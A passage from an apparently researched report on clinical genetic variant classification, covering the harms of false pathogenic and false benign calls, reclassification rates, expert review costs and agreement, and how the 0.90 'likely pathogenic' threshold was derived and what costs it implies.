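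Errors can spread to unrelated families through the databases. Sharo, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*, note that a wrong classification can become evidence for the next variant. The variant in the four-year-old girl with seizures got two of its nine points from an earlier classification. If that classification were wrong, her variant would drop to seven points and still be likely pathogenic, but a variant with less evidence could fall to VUS. Many variant effect predictors also learn from catalogued variants, so a wrong entry can influence their scores.

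### Why a later correction comes too late

Some of the harms of a false pathogenic call stop when the laboratory corrects it. A person who has had unnecessary heart scans every year can cancel the next one, and a teenager can return to competitive sport, although not to the seasons already missed. Surgery is different because most of the harm happens at once. In the *BRCA2* family, three of the older women had their ovaries removed in November 2015, four months after the first relative's result. Myriad revised the variant's classification more than three years later.

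That delay was not unusual. In the group of patients from which Slavin and colleagues drew their 25 cases, half of all reclassifications took longer than 3.55 years, and the slowest took 20.2 years. A laboratory that expects to correct its mistakes eventually can use a lower F for a gene that leads to surveillance than for one that leads to surgery. The correction also has to reach the patient. *Patient perspectives on variant reclassification after cancer susceptibility testing* describes a participant who learned of a reclassification only because another centre had tested a relative.

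### What a missed variant costs

A false benign call harms patients by leaving their treatment unchanged, so the harm is less visible than that of an unnecessary operation. *Public variant databases* summarises a mother's account, given in a lawsuit, of an uncertain result that had the same effect. Her son, Christian Millare, was born in 2005 and began having seizures at four months. In 2007 a laboratory called Athena tested him for Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy caused by variants in the gene *SCN1A*, and reported a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). His doctors continued with standard anticonvulsants, which can make seizures worse in Dravet syndrome, and he died of a seizure in January 2008. Athena issued a revised report in 2015 that listed the variant as pathogenic.

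For long QT syndrome, we can judge M from reported figures. *The Clinical Diagnosis and Management of Long QT Syndrome* puts the risk of sudden death at about 5% a year in patients with symptoms, and their ten-year mortality at about 50%. In a series of treated patients reported by Mayo Clinic Laboratories, 92% had no symptoms after treatment. Fifty patients had a cardiac event, which implies a total of roughly 600, and two of them died suddenly. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of treatment if many of the treated patients had never had symptoms. Even so, missing a real case must do far more harm on average than the needless defibrillator did in the Mayo family. Real cases are also easy to miss, because sudden death is often the first symptom.

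In hereditary cancer, a variant can be classified correctly only after cancer has developed. The tennis player Chris Evert lost her sister to ovarian cancer in January 2020. Her sister's *BRCA1* variant had been classified as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) and was later reclassified as pathogenic. Evert then tested positive for the same variant and had preventive surgery, during which her doctors discovered early ovarian cancer.

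Slavin and colleagues list 16 patients whose VUS was reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Nine had variants in *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*, and all nine were women who had already had breast or ovarian cancer. An earlier answer might have led them to consider preventive surgery or PARP inhibitors, drugs used against *BRCA*-related tumours. One of the women had breast cancer at 37 and ovarian cancer at 52, and died at 53. Slavin and colleagues don't say whether her first report came early enough for the correct classification to have helped her.

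*How does re-classification of variants of unknown significance (VUS) impact the management* followed 459 patients with *BRCA* variants that the laboratory had first classified as VUS or likely benign. The laboratory later upgraded 13 variants to pathogenic or likely pathogenic, which changed the result for 31 patients (6.8%). Another 46 patients had variants that went from likely benign to VUS. Benign classifications can therefore be wrong too, but laboratories have little reason to reopen them, and if a filter removed the variant, there is no report to amend.

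A missed variant can also affect a child who has not yet been conceived. One family sued a testing company for more than $150 million over a variant in *ABCD1*, a gene linked to a disease that can destroy the brain's white matter in boys. The mother had tested positive for the variant before the child's birth, but the company classified it as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) and did not report it. The company's law firm, GRSM, announced a "significant victory" shortly before the trial was due to start.

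### What the courts have added to the price

Neither of these lawsuits gives a usable value for M, because the $150 million was a demand and the laboratory won the Dravet case. The DNA Exchange's *What A Mess* (2020) reported that a South Carolina court had granted the company summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. According to *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation*, the court found too little evidence that the misclassification had led to the boy's death. The same review says no court has yet held anyone liable for failing to reanalyse a result or to contact a patient about a new one.

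Plaintiffs do have the advantage of hindsight. *From Genetics to Genomics* points out that a VUS looks like a mistake once the variant is known to be harmful, even though a court is supposed to judge the laboratory by what it could have known at the time. Rashkin, Kingham and colleagues nevertheless expect most claims over reclassified variants to fail, especially if the laboratory was not negligent, and they propose a compensation programme for patients who can demonstrate harm. Until such a programme exists, a laboratory that estimated F and M from its own legal losses would put both close to zero and review almost nothing.

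### What an uncertain report costs

A VUS should not change the patient's care, and the last section gave it an invented cost of $1,000 for worry and extra appointments. There seems to be no published figure for either. The harm is greater when a doctor or patient treats the VUS as a pathogenic result. Medical Xpress (2017) described research in which about half of the women with a VUS in *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* had both breasts removed, and many surgeons treated them the same way as women with pathogenic variants.

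Some of those women would have chosen the same operation after a negative result, because of their family history or an existing cancer, and the 50% figure includes them. The PLOS blog *DNA Science* repeated Myriad's estimate of hundreds to thousands of unnecessary operations. Myriad had a commercial interest, as it was promoting its own database, which had a low rate of uncertain results, over the public one.

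Even a modest share of misread reports would change the earlier calculation. Suppose that one woman in ten with a VUS has an operation only because her report was misread, and that it costs her $30,000, the invented value of F. Misreading then raises the average cost of a VUS by $3,000, to $4,000. A faultless reviewer who charges $150 is now worth consulting if more than 3.75% of reviews settle the variant, compared with 15% when a VUS cost $1,000. Clearer reports or better-informed surgeons might reduce the same harm more cheaply than extra reviews.

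A VUS can also turn out to be pathogenic. *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* examined the records of 2,715 people at four American cancer centres. About 8% of those with a VUS had it reclassified, and 11.3% of the reclassified variants became results doctors could act on.

### How often laboratories revise a class

The largest count of reclassified variants covers 1.45 million people, nearly all of them women, whom one commercial laboratory tested for hereditary cancer between 2006 and 2018. The laboratory issued 59,955 amended reports. It moved 61 of the 9,112 different variants it had first called pathogenic or likely pathogenic (0.7%) to another clinical category. It did the same for 15 of 8,995 benign or likely benign variants (0.2%) and 2,048 of 26,670 variants of uncertain significance (7.7%). Of those 2,048, it upgraded 178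 to pathogenic or likely pathogenic and downgraded nearly all the others.

After the story of the seven women, the Basser Center, which specialises in *BRCA*-related cancers, reassured patients that such downgrades are extremely rare. It ruled them out for the best-known *BRCA* variants, such as three that are common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry.

Outside hereditary cancer, pathogenic classifications have been much less stable. *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases* re-examined variants that laboratories had reported to heart patients between 2012 and 2021. *Re-evaluation and re-analysis of 152 research exomes* re-analysed its families' exomes (the protein-coding parts of their genomes) after five years. *Next-generation sequencing and comprehensive data reassessment in 263 adult patients* reassessed data from patients with muscle and nerve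 diseases.

| Patients | Pathogenic or likely pathogenic at first | Later moved to a lower class |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 million people, hereditary cancer | 9,112 variants | 61 (0.7%) |
| 618 patients, inherited heart disease | 289 variants | at least 131 (45%) |
| 152 research exomes | 57 variants | 10 (18%) |
| Adults with neuromuscular disease | 53 "solved" cases | 3 (6%) |

In the exome study, 8 of the 20 likely pathogenic variants were downgraded, compared with only 2 of the 37 pathogenic ones. Among the heart patients' variants, the number classified as likely pathogenic similarly dropped from 226 to 77, while the number classified as pathogenic rose from 63 to 81. *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions* cites an even larger drop for inherited arrhythmias, where 71.2% of the variants classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic in 2010 had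 become VUS by 2020.

Many of these downgrades reflect stricter rules, and a variant downgraded to VUS may still cause disease, as the *BRCA2* family's might. The 45% figure therefore overstates the share of heart variants that were false pathogenic calls. The 0.7% figure for hereditary cancer is probably too low.

A laboratory revises a variant's class only if somebody looks at the variant again and finds something new. Slavin and colleagues describe some laboratories that periodically recheck every variant in their databases and others that wait for a doctor to send new information. Rates of VUS reclassification at the four American cancer centres ranged from 4.8% to 20.2%, and this fourfold difference is more likely to reflect how and when laboratories recheck variants than how often they were wrong. Rare variants are less likely to be reclassified. In the count of 1.45 million people,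 the laboratory reclassified 7.7% of its distinct VUS but 24.9% of its VUS reports, because the variants it resolved were mostly ones it had seen in many patients. A variant wrongly classified as pathogenic and found in only one family could keep that class indefinitely.

Sharo and colleagues looked for classification errors without waiting for revisions. They searched the DNA of 2,504 adults, all healthy enough to consent to a genome project, for combinations of variants that two databases listed as causing metabolic diseases of newborns. These diseases are so rare that fewer than one of the adults should have had one. About a hundred times as many adults appeared affected based on variants in the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), a commercial catalogue drawn from published papers, as based on variants in ClinVar. HGMD therefore had far more errors, even though ClinVar's pathogenic and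 likely pathogenic variants had changed class six times as often as HGMD's. This makes a low revision rate weak evidence that a database's classifications are right.

In a similar check on *SCN1A*, the Dravet syndrome gene, *Evaluation of Presumably Disease Causing SCN1A Variants* found eight published "pathogenic" missense variants among patients with common forms of epilepsy and concluded that seven were not pathogenic. Most of these patients had milder disease than Dravet syndrome, so the search probably favored variants that were less likely to be harmful. Still, the result shows the opposite risk to the one in the Millare case, because a laboratory that had called *SCN1A* variants pathogenic more readily would have given some children the wrong diagnosis.

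### How the balance shifts from one test to another

In a focus group for *Reinterpretation, reclassification, and its downstream effects*, a laboratory geneticist said that downgrading a variant from pathogenic to VUS may be a "calamity", comparable to missing a mutation. On that view, F is about equal to M. One person's opinion isn't enough to establish the ratio, and no published estimate compares the two errors across different kinds of test, but rough arithmetic shows how much the ratio can vary.

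In the family that Marcus describes, 7 of the 11 people with the *BRCA* variant had their ovaries removed. If other families responded the same way, 1,000 false pathogenic calls in healthy women would lead to about 640 needless operations. The risks on Mathes's report imply that 1,000 false benign calls in healthy women would lead to up to 260 extra ovarian cancers by age 70, most of which surgery might have prevented. M is then larger than F if one ovarian cancer is worse than about two and a half needless ovary removals. Most people would probably say it is, though a woman of 30 who wants children might find the comparison closer than a woman of 60 would. The estimate leaves out breast cancer and mastectomy, and it treats one family's choices as typical.

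Carrier screening tests healthy people who may have children. For a recessive disease, a child is affected only if both parents pass on a pathogenic variant, so most errors do little harm. Suppose one person in 50 carries a pathogenic variant in the gene. Of 1,000 people with a false benign result, 20 have a carrier partner, and on average five of the 1,000 couples' first children will have the disease. If the 1,000 results were false pathogenic instead, a prenatal test would make a healthy fetus look affected in five of the first pregnancies.

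If the gene is on the X chromosome, as *ABCD1* is, a negative result for a female carrier's partner does not lower the risk to their sons. On average, half of her sons inherit the variant, and these sons make up a quarter of all her children.

| Kind of test | Per 1,000 false pathogenic calls | Per 1,000 false benign calls |
|---|---|---|
| *BRCA* test, healthy woman | About 640 needless removals of the ovaries | Up to 260 extra ovarian cancers |
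| Carrier screen, recessive gene | 5 healthy first pregnancies that look affected | 5 affected first children |
| Carrier screen, woman, X-linked gene | 250 healthy first pregnancies that look affected | 250 first-born sons with the variant |

The ratio of F to M in carrier screening depends on what parents do with the result. Slavin and colleagues note that some people decide against having children because of a variant in the family, while others have embryos tested. If parents would end a pregnancy over a false result, F could be as large as M or larger. The overall stakes also differ fiftyfold between the two carrier screens, so if expert review costs the same for both genes, a probability of pathogenicity too low to justify review for the recessive gene may easily justify it for the X-linked gene.

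In a critically ill newborn, the ratio depends mostly on whether the disease can be treated. Many of the metabolic disorders that Sharo and colleagues studied cause permanent disability or death unless treatment starts early, so M is very high. A false pathogenic call does much less harm if doctors can check it quickly, and for many of these disorders they can do this by measuring substances in the baby's blood. The baby might spend a few days on a special diet. In such cases, a laboratory should lean towards calling the variant pathogenic while it waits for the blood result, and it has to count the harm of any delay when deciding whether to send the variant to an expert.

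For a newborn with a suspected untreatable disorder, however, a false pathogenic call is worse than a missed variant. Missing the variant changes little for the baby, although it leaves the parents unaware of the risk to their next child. A false pathogenic call could lead doctors and parents to stop intensive care for a baby who might have recovered.

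## What does expert review cost, and how often do experts agree?

The worked examples of the cost rule assumed that a review costs $150 and that reviewers misjudge 1–2% of variants. Published review times suggest that $150 is high for an analyst's time alone. Far more importantly, the assumed error rates seem too low given the published disagreements between experts.

### How long a review takes

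Olfson, Cottrell and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of Medically Actionable Secondary Findings in the 1000 Genomes*, searched the DNA of 1,092 research volunteers for secondary findings, which are disease-causing variants unrelated to the reason for sequencing. Software reduced about 70,000 variants in 56 genes to 237 that the HGMD catalogue listed as disease-causing. Checking the literature took about an hour and a half per variant (range 30 minutes to three hours) and left 15 candidates. A laboratory specialist and a physician then each spent about an hour on every candidate, and they agreed that seven were pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The manual review took about 385 hours in total, or 55 hours per confirmed variant.

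A laboratory at Mount Sinai in New York reported very different review times in the same year. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2015), in *ClinLabGeneticist*, describe software that gives reviewers access to databases, papers and the raw sequence from one screen. They say most variants took one or two minutes and well-documented ones about 15 at most. They built the software themselves and don't explain how they timed the reviews.

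Better software explains only part of the gap. Most of the Mount Sinai variants had no clear evidence of pathogenicity, so the reviewer had little to read. All 237 variants in the other study had published claims that they caused disease, and someone had to check those claims. Olfson and colleagues also say reviewing had become much faster since they started in 2013.

Review time also depends on how well the reviewer knows the gene. In *Prevalence of pathogenic/likely pathogenic variants in the 24 cancer genes* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2018), 17 reviewers assessed 115 variants and estimated their own review times. The median was 30 minutes, with a range of five minutes to four hours. The first variant in a gene took a median of 60 minutes, presumably because the reviewer had to learn about the gene. A laboratory can therefore save time by sending all the variants in one gene to the same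 person. These estimates exclude quality checks, second reviews and time spent resolving disagreements.

Estimates of review time may also leave out the writing of the report. *Time and motion study of familial bowel and breast cancer* (Quin, Cotton and Macrae, 2011) surveyed laboratories in the Australian state of Victoria. When staff did both tasks by hand, the search took 102 and the report took 60, in units that must be minutes. When software did part of the search and all of the report, the total was 28.5.

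Recent figures are scarce. *Exploring the strengths and limitations of AI-driven variant prioritization versus manual curation* estimates four to eight hours of manual work per patient. The estimate is based on experience with cases like the 22 in the paper, all suspected immune disorders that earlier sequencing had failed to explain. Austin-Tse and colleagues found an average within that range, 7.3 hours per case, in large laboratories.

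### What the time costs in wages

*Balancing automation and expertise* (Madenidou, Rice and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of review time from British salaries for clinical scientists and bioinformaticians of £47,810 to £54,710 a year. Its totals work out at roughly £24 to £29 an hour. The table applies that rate to the times above.

| What the staff did | Staff time | Wages |
|---|---|---|
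| Most variants, purpose-built software (Wang and colleagues) | 1–2 minutes | £0.40–£1 |
| Variant with a published record, one review (Kim and colleagues) | 30 minutes | £12–£15 |
| Literature check and two experts (Olfson and colleagues) | 3.5 hours | £84–£102 |
| Whole difficult case (*Exploring the strengths and limitations of AI-driven variant prioritization versus manual curation*) | 4–8 hours | £96–£232 |

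These are minimum costs because they exclude pensions, paid leave, buildings and software licences, and because a physician or laboratory director earns more than the staff in the calculation. Costs per case also depend heavily on review times that nobody measured. Madenidou and colleagues assumed five minutes for each of the 8,391 variants that remained across 140 people after an expert's filters were applied, which comes to about £130 a person. When they assumed 10 to 15 minutes for fully manual work, the cost rose to £240–£430.

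At $1.30 to the pound, a half-hour review costs less than $20 in wages, or about $40 if we double that for overheads. Using $40 instead of the worked example's $150 widens the review range only slightly, from 0.0125–0.975 to about 0.011–0.979, because the reviewer's mistakes still cost an expected $600 per variant.

### Tests, delay and backlog

Some reviews lead to further laboratory work. Under Mount Sinai's rules, a variant in a gene that fits the patient's illness goes for Sanger sequencing, an older method used to confirm a result, unless the reviewer calls it benign. This includes variants that the reviewer calls "likely benign" or suspects are technical errors. As with the tests on the four-year-old girl's parents, a laboratory should add the cost of sequencing to r, the cost of a review, but only when it wouldn't have run the test after an automated call.

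Delays in diagnosis can cost more than the reviewer's wages. A review article, *AI in variant analysis*, puts the average time to diagnosis of a rare disease at 4 to 19 years and the avoidable cost at $86,000 to $516,000 per patient. If the lower cost corresponds to the shorter time and the higher cost to the longer time, each day without a diagnosis costs $60 to $75. *Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Critically Ill Infants and Children* reports that laboratories using an Australian data-sharing platform took an average of 17 days to resolve differences in classification. At those rates, a 17-day wait costs $1,000 to $1,300, many times the reviewer's wages.

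This estimate is very rough because the cost of a long search for a diagnosis isn't spread evenly over the years. A patient whose variant turns out to be harmless loses little by waiting, so in the cost rule, the delay should count mainly against reviewing variants that are probably pathogenic. If the review ends in a VUS, the wait can be much longer. An upgrade from VUS to likely pathogenic or pathogenic takes 19 months on average, according to earlier work cited in *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*.

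When reviewers are scarce, even a slightly wider review range can delay every patient in the queue, including those whose variants most need an expert. An analyst who needs half an hour per variant can finish 14 in a seven-hour day. If the software defers 15 a day, the backlog grows by one each day, and after 230 working days a new variant waits more than three weeks for review.

There seem to be no published counts of variants awaiting review or of unfilled posts, but several laboratories describe the problem. Wang and colleagues expected their software to handle several hundred families a month, up from 30, but said they would need more reviewers. In *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care*, Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues (2026) list clinicians' lack of time among the reasons hospitals seldom re-examine old results. They cite a survey of 28 laboratories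 in which 86% re-examined a case only when a clinician asked, and just one had automated any of the work.

### How often experts agree in ordinary work

Kim and colleagues gave a random 36 of their 115 variants to a second reviewer, who chose the same class as the first for 30 (83.3%). The reviewers resolved the other six through discussion. In one patient described by Wang and colleagues, two reviewers disagreed on three of seven variants. For two of these, one reviewer chose VUS and the other chose sequencing artefact. For the third, one chose likely pathogenic and the other chose VUS. The group met and classified all three as VUS.

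Even experts who agree on what to report may choose different classes. For two of the seven variants that Olfson and colleagues confirmed, the specialist chose likely pathogenic and the physician chose pathogenic. That difference would rarely change a patient's care, but the choice between likely pathogenic and variant of uncertain significance (VUS) often would.

Laboratories differed more widely when they first used the 2015 rules. *Performance of ACMG-AMP Variant-Interpretation Guidelines among Nine Laboratories* (Amendola et al., 2016) compared the members of CSER, an American research consortium. All nine laboratories classified nine of the 99 variants, and three laboratories classified each of the other 90. The laboratories that received a variant all chose the same one of the five classes for only 34% of the variants, rising to 71% after discussion.

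### The 2026 pilot

Curators agreed much more often in the pilot of the draft standard, version 4.0. Biesecker and colleagues gave 30 variants to curators (the staff who collect and weigh evidence) from 28 institutions, and each variant received about 26 classifications. For 28 of the 30 variants, more than 90% of curators chose the same class when the five classes were merged into three (pathogenic or likely pathogenic, VUS, and benign or likely benign).

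Curators disagreed most about a deletion that removes part of a protein and leaves the rest intact. Sixteen called it likely pathogenic and ten called it a variant of uncertain significance, so it would depend on the reviewer whether a patient with this variant received a result that doctors act on.

The pilot and the CSER study measured agreement differently. Biesecker and colleagues report the share of the pilot's curators who chose the most common class, while the CSER study's 34% counts only variants on which every laboratory agreed. From the pilot's full results, one can calculate that three curators picked at random would all have chosen the same one of five classes about 80% of the time, more than twice the CSER figure.

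The new rules probably account for some of that improvement, since curators follow flow diagrams through each step. But Biesecker and colleagues also supplied the evidence, including clinical data and estimates of how common the disease is, so that differences in access to it would not affect the results. In ordinary work, analysts have to find the evidence themselves. Suppose one published family settles a variant's class, and two analysts searching independently each have a 90% chance of finding the paper. In 18% of cases, exactly one will find it, and the two may well disagree even if they would judge the same evidence identically.

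Some evidence isn't available to every laboratory, such as Myriad's files on the *BRCA2* variant in the Colorado teacher's family. The pilot's variants were also chosen to test particular steps of the draft, and the curators came from laboratories with expertise in classification. The 90% figure therefore measures how consistently experienced people apply the draft to a complete file. Agreement is probably lower between laboratories that collect their own evidence.

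The draft may also have changed since, because Biesecker and colleagues were revising it in response to the pilot. They expected to open a third phase to everyone in March 2026, but it began on 14 July, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026).

### What "Predict data only" probably means

All 25 curators who assessed one missense variant in the pilot called it likely pathogenic. The variant was labelled "Predict data only" and had an expected score of eight points, two more than that class requires. If the label is taken literally, a variant effect predictor alone moved the variant into a class that doctors act on, which the 2015 guideline advises against.

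Biesecker and colleagues do not define the label, and there seems to be no official definition elsewhere. The score of eight points makes the literal reading doubtful. Strong evidence from a predictor is worth four points (Bergquist, 2025), and the recommendations Pejaver describes in *Expanding and automating the calibration of computational tools for clinical variant classification* let predictors count as strong evidence at most. Unless the draft has raised that limit, at least four of the eight points came from something other than a predictor.

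Other variants are the most likely source. In ELLA's notes on an older draft, the curator converts the predictor's score into points, then compares the variant with others at or near the same position. The pilot's calculator also has steps for such "informative" variants. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft data model, groups predictive and functional evidence together, separately from observations of people. "Predict data only" therefore probably means that the curators had a predictor score and the classes of neighbouring variants, but no patients, population data or assay to count.

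The literal reading is still possible, because Zifo's *ACMG V4 Draft Preview* (2025), a vendor's account of a workshop on the draft, says that a single evidence code can make a variant likely pathogenic. On either reading, the curators classified the variant by applying fixed rules to a file they were given, which a rule engine could also do. The pilot did not test whether an expert who searched for patients or assays would have kept the variant in that class.

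### How often experts may be wrong together

Biesecker and colleagues also asked the curators whether they agreed with the class they had reached. A second missense variant, labelled "Predict data only", scored −1, just enough for likely benign under the draft. All 26 curators classified it as likely benign, but 11 disagreed with that result. For a variant with only population data, also at −1, 11 of the 26 curators also disagreed with the result. In an earlier stage of the pilot, with 20 variants, all 19 curators had classified a variant as likely benign, but 8 thought population data were too weak for that class.

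So curators can all agree because of the rules even when they doubt the answer, and their doubts may also be wrong. Biesecker and colleagues compared the classifications with the classes they expected the draft to produce, not with later evidence of who became ill.

Disagreement between reviewers sets a minimum for their error rate. When two reviewers choose different classes, at least one is wrong. Kim and colleagues' reviewers differed on one variant in six, so at least one in twelve of their classifications (8.3%) was wrong. The true rate could be higher, because this minimum excludes variants on which both made the same mistake. The rate of harmful errors could be lower, because some of the disagreements may have been between neighbouring classes such as benign and likely benign.

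The figure was lower in the pilot, where 26 of 799 classifications (3.3%) fell outside the most common of the three merged classes. This gives some idea of how often a curator with a complete file disagrees with colleagues, but it isn't an error rate, since the majority can be wrong.

The table applies the cost rule to show how much the difference matters. It still uses the invented costs of $30,000 for a false pathogenic call and $60,000 for a false benign one, and it assumes that a review costs $40 and that the error rate is the same for harmless and pathogenic variants.

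| Variants the reviewer misjudges | Review range |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.016–0.940 |
| 8% | 0.042–0.851 |

With the more accurate reviewer, a laboratory should send a variant with a probability of 0.90 for review. With the less accurate one, it should accept the software's pathogenic call if the probability is well calibrated. The two choices cost the same when the reviewer misjudges about 5% of variants, and the available evidence doesn't show whether a typical reviewer's error rate is above or below that.

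Adding a second reviewer could help more than speeding up the first. Suppose that two reviewers each misjudge 5% of variants, independently, and that discussion always settles their differences correctly. Both are then wrong on 0.25% of variants. For a variant at 0.90, the expected cost of the remaining errors falls from $2,850 to about $140, for perhaps another $40 of staff time. Real savings would be smaller, because two people who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and reviewers who disagree can still settle on the wrong class. To limit shared mistakes, the second reviewer should search for evidence before seeing the first reviewer's file.

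## Where do the thresholds in clinical genetics come from, and what costs do they imply?

The class "likely pathogenic" begins at a probability of 0.90, and doctors act on results in that class. The workgroup that chose this threshold in 2015 based it on surveys, meetings and its own sense of how much error people would accept. It did not derive the figure by weighing the harm of a false pathogenic call against the harm of a missed variant and the cost of a review, so the
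 threshold gives a laboratory little basis for deciding when software needs no expert.

### From 95% to 90%

Geneticists first tied variant classes to probabilities in hereditary cancer. An earlier database of *BRCA* variants had recorded clinical importance as "yes", "no" or "unknown", and according to *The Clinical Significance of Unknown Sequence Variants in BRCA Genes*, "unknown" covered probabilities from 0.1% to 99%. In February 2008 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convened a working group to set common standards. In *Sequence Variant Classification and Reporting*, Plon, Eccles and colleagues (2008) published the group's proposal for five classes, each with advice on caring for the patient's relatives.

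A Mayo Clinic table adapted from the proposal defines "definitely pathogenic" as a probability above 0.99 and "likely pathogenic" as 0.95 to 0.99. For both classes, the advice was to test relatives for the variant and give carriers full high-risk surveillance. For the two benign classes, which covered probabilities below 0.05, the advice was to treat the patient as if the test had found nothing. So only the cut-offs at 0.95 and 0.05 changed anyone's care.

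The 2015 ACMG/AMP guideline kept five classes but had to cover every disease caused by a single gene. Richards and colleagues sent surveys to more than 100 laboratories in the United States and Canada. Eleven laboratories shared their protocols for assessing variants, and the workgroup used these to develop its criteria and the rules for combining them. Laboratories used the word "likely" for a wide range of probabilities, so the workgroup proposed "greater than 90%" as a common definition.

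The workgroup knew about IARC's 95% threshold but chose a lower figure because it felt that clinicians and patients would tolerate a slightly higher chance of error. Feedback at an open forum supported this view. But the workgroup consisted of laboratory directors and clinicians, and the forum took place at a professional conference, so it had little direct evidence of what patients would tolerate. The lower figure also doubles the error rate at the cut-off from one call in twenty to one in ten, which is a larger change than "slightly" suggests.

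Richards and colleagues added that most variants lacked the data to support a numerical probability. In 2015, then, the 90% threshold was a guide to how sure laboratories should feel before using the word "likely", because no one could yet calculate a variant's probability from the criteria.

### How the rules became a probability scale

Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018) supplied the calculation in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*. Bayes' rule updates a prior probability with each piece of evidence. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A prior of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, and the final odds are converted back into a probability.

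The guideline graded evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, but assigned no numerical factors to these grades. Tavtigian and colleagues assumed that the pieces of evidence are independent and that each grade's factor is the factor below it raised to a fixed power. When they set the power to 2, seven pairs of rules for "pathogenic" had identical odds within each pair, as did ten pairs for "likely pathogenic". No other power they tried produced more than one such pair. The matches reflect how often the 2015 workgroup let two pieces of evidence from one grade replace one from the grade above.

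Tavtigian and colleagues then looked for a factor for very strong evidence and a prior that would put the rules in the right classes. With a factor of 350 and a prior of 0.10, strong evidence multiplies the odds by 18.7, moderate evidence by 4.3 and supporting evidence by 2.08. Five of the six rules for "likely pathogenic" then give a probability of 0.900. The guideline had no number for "pathogenic", so they took 0.99 from the IARC classes.

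They chose a prior of 0.10 for three reasons. A gene panel might find about ten variants, perhaps one of which causes the patient's disease. Measurements in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* had given a similar figure for missense and some other variants. And the guideline classifies a variant that meets no criteria as a VUS, which only makes sense if the prior is at least 0.10.

The 0.90 probability for "likely pathogenic" variants was the target of the search, so the result is not evidence that nine in ten of them cause disease. Other combinations could also have met the target, such as a factor of 81 with a prior of 0.25. Members of the 2015 workgroup told Tavtigian and colleagues that they had not considered Bayes' rule. The exercise did show that the workgroup's judgements were nearly all consistent with one another.

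Two of the 18 combining rules did not fit the calculation. Under the 2015 rules, two pieces of strong evidence make a variant "pathogenic", but the calculated probability that it is pathogenic is only 0.975. One very strong and one moderate piece make it only "likely pathogenic", although the calculated probability is 0.994. A rule engine that follows the 2015 rules literally therefore releases some "pathogenic" calls with a one in forty chance of error. At the invented cost of $30,000 per false pathogenic call, each of those calls costs $750 on average, compared with $300 for a call at 0.99.

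In *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*, Tavtigian, Harrison and colleagues (2020) turned the factors into points that can be added. Each point multiplies the odds of pathogenicity by about 2.08. Most people at a workshop in November 2013 had preferred a point system, but the 2015 workgroup decided that points would imply a precision the science didn't support.

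*Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied the points to 6,606 variants that expert panels had classified, and 299 (4.5%) changed class. Seventy-one variants dropped from pathogenic or likely pathogenic to VUS, while only five went from VUS to likely pathogenic.

### The same points with a different prior

Tavtigian, Harrison and colleagues identify a weakness in the points system, which is that it locks in a narrow range of priors. If very strong evidence multiplies the odds by 350, the 2015 rules work for priors from 0.10 to 0.32. The table shows a calculation of what a given number of points means at both ends of that range and at 0.01, a plausible prior for a variant in a healthy person. It uses the classes from the British guideline.

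| Points | Class | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.10 | Prior 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Likely benign | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0 | VUS | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 3 | VUS | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 5 | VUS | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 6 | Likely pathogenic | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 8 | Likely pathogenic | 0.78 | 0.975 | 0.994 |
| 10 | Pathogenic | 0.94 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

With a prior of 0.10, the samples from the four-year-old girl's parents took her variant from 0.81 (five points) to 0.99 (nine points).

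Suppose a screening programme finds a variant with six points in a healthy adult. If the prior probability is 0.01, the variant is more likely to be harmless than pathogenic. Out of 100 such calls, 55 would be false, and the average cost per call would be $16,500, compared with $3,000 at a probability of 0.90. The programme would need ten points to reach 0.90 and thirteen to reach 0.99. Software that applies the usual point ranges to screening data will therefore make far more false pathogenic calls than its labels imply, even if it adds up the evidence perfectly.

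The guideline requires that a variant's class not depend on who carries it, but the prior depends on how the laboratory came across the variant. If other laboratories have already found the variant in several affected families, those families contribute points, and the result also holds for a healthy carrier. The problem arises when a variant first appears in a healthy person, because its points have to come from sources such as a predictor and its absence from population databases, and there is no sick patient to raise the prior.

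In patients with symptoms, the error can go the other way. If a doctor is fairly sure which gene is responsible, a prior of 0.50 might be reasonable, and three points of evidence would then be enough to reach a posterior probability of 0.90. Durkie and colleagues say that laboratories often don't have this prior unless the doctor has asked for a single gene or is testing for one suspected diagnosis. They want doctors to tell the laboratory how likely a single-gene cause is and, where possible, which genes they suspect. A model that receives only a file of variants lacks this information.

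The boundary with "likely benign" is even more sensitive. A variant with no evidence has the prior probability of 0.10, which is exactly the boundary, so a single benign point makes it "likely benign". With a prior of 0.32, the same point leaves an 18% chance that the variant causes disease.

Laboratories differ in how they classify a variant with a score of −1. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes* counts it as likely benign, whereas *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* counts it as a VUS. British laboratories need at least two criteria to call a variant likely benign, so one benign point alone leaves it a VUS. Many of the curators in the 2026 pilot also doubted the class that the draft rules gave to variants with this score.

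### What 0.90 implies about costs

We can use the cost rule to work out which costs would make a given cut-off right. Those costs depend on what happens to a variant that falls just short of the cut-off.

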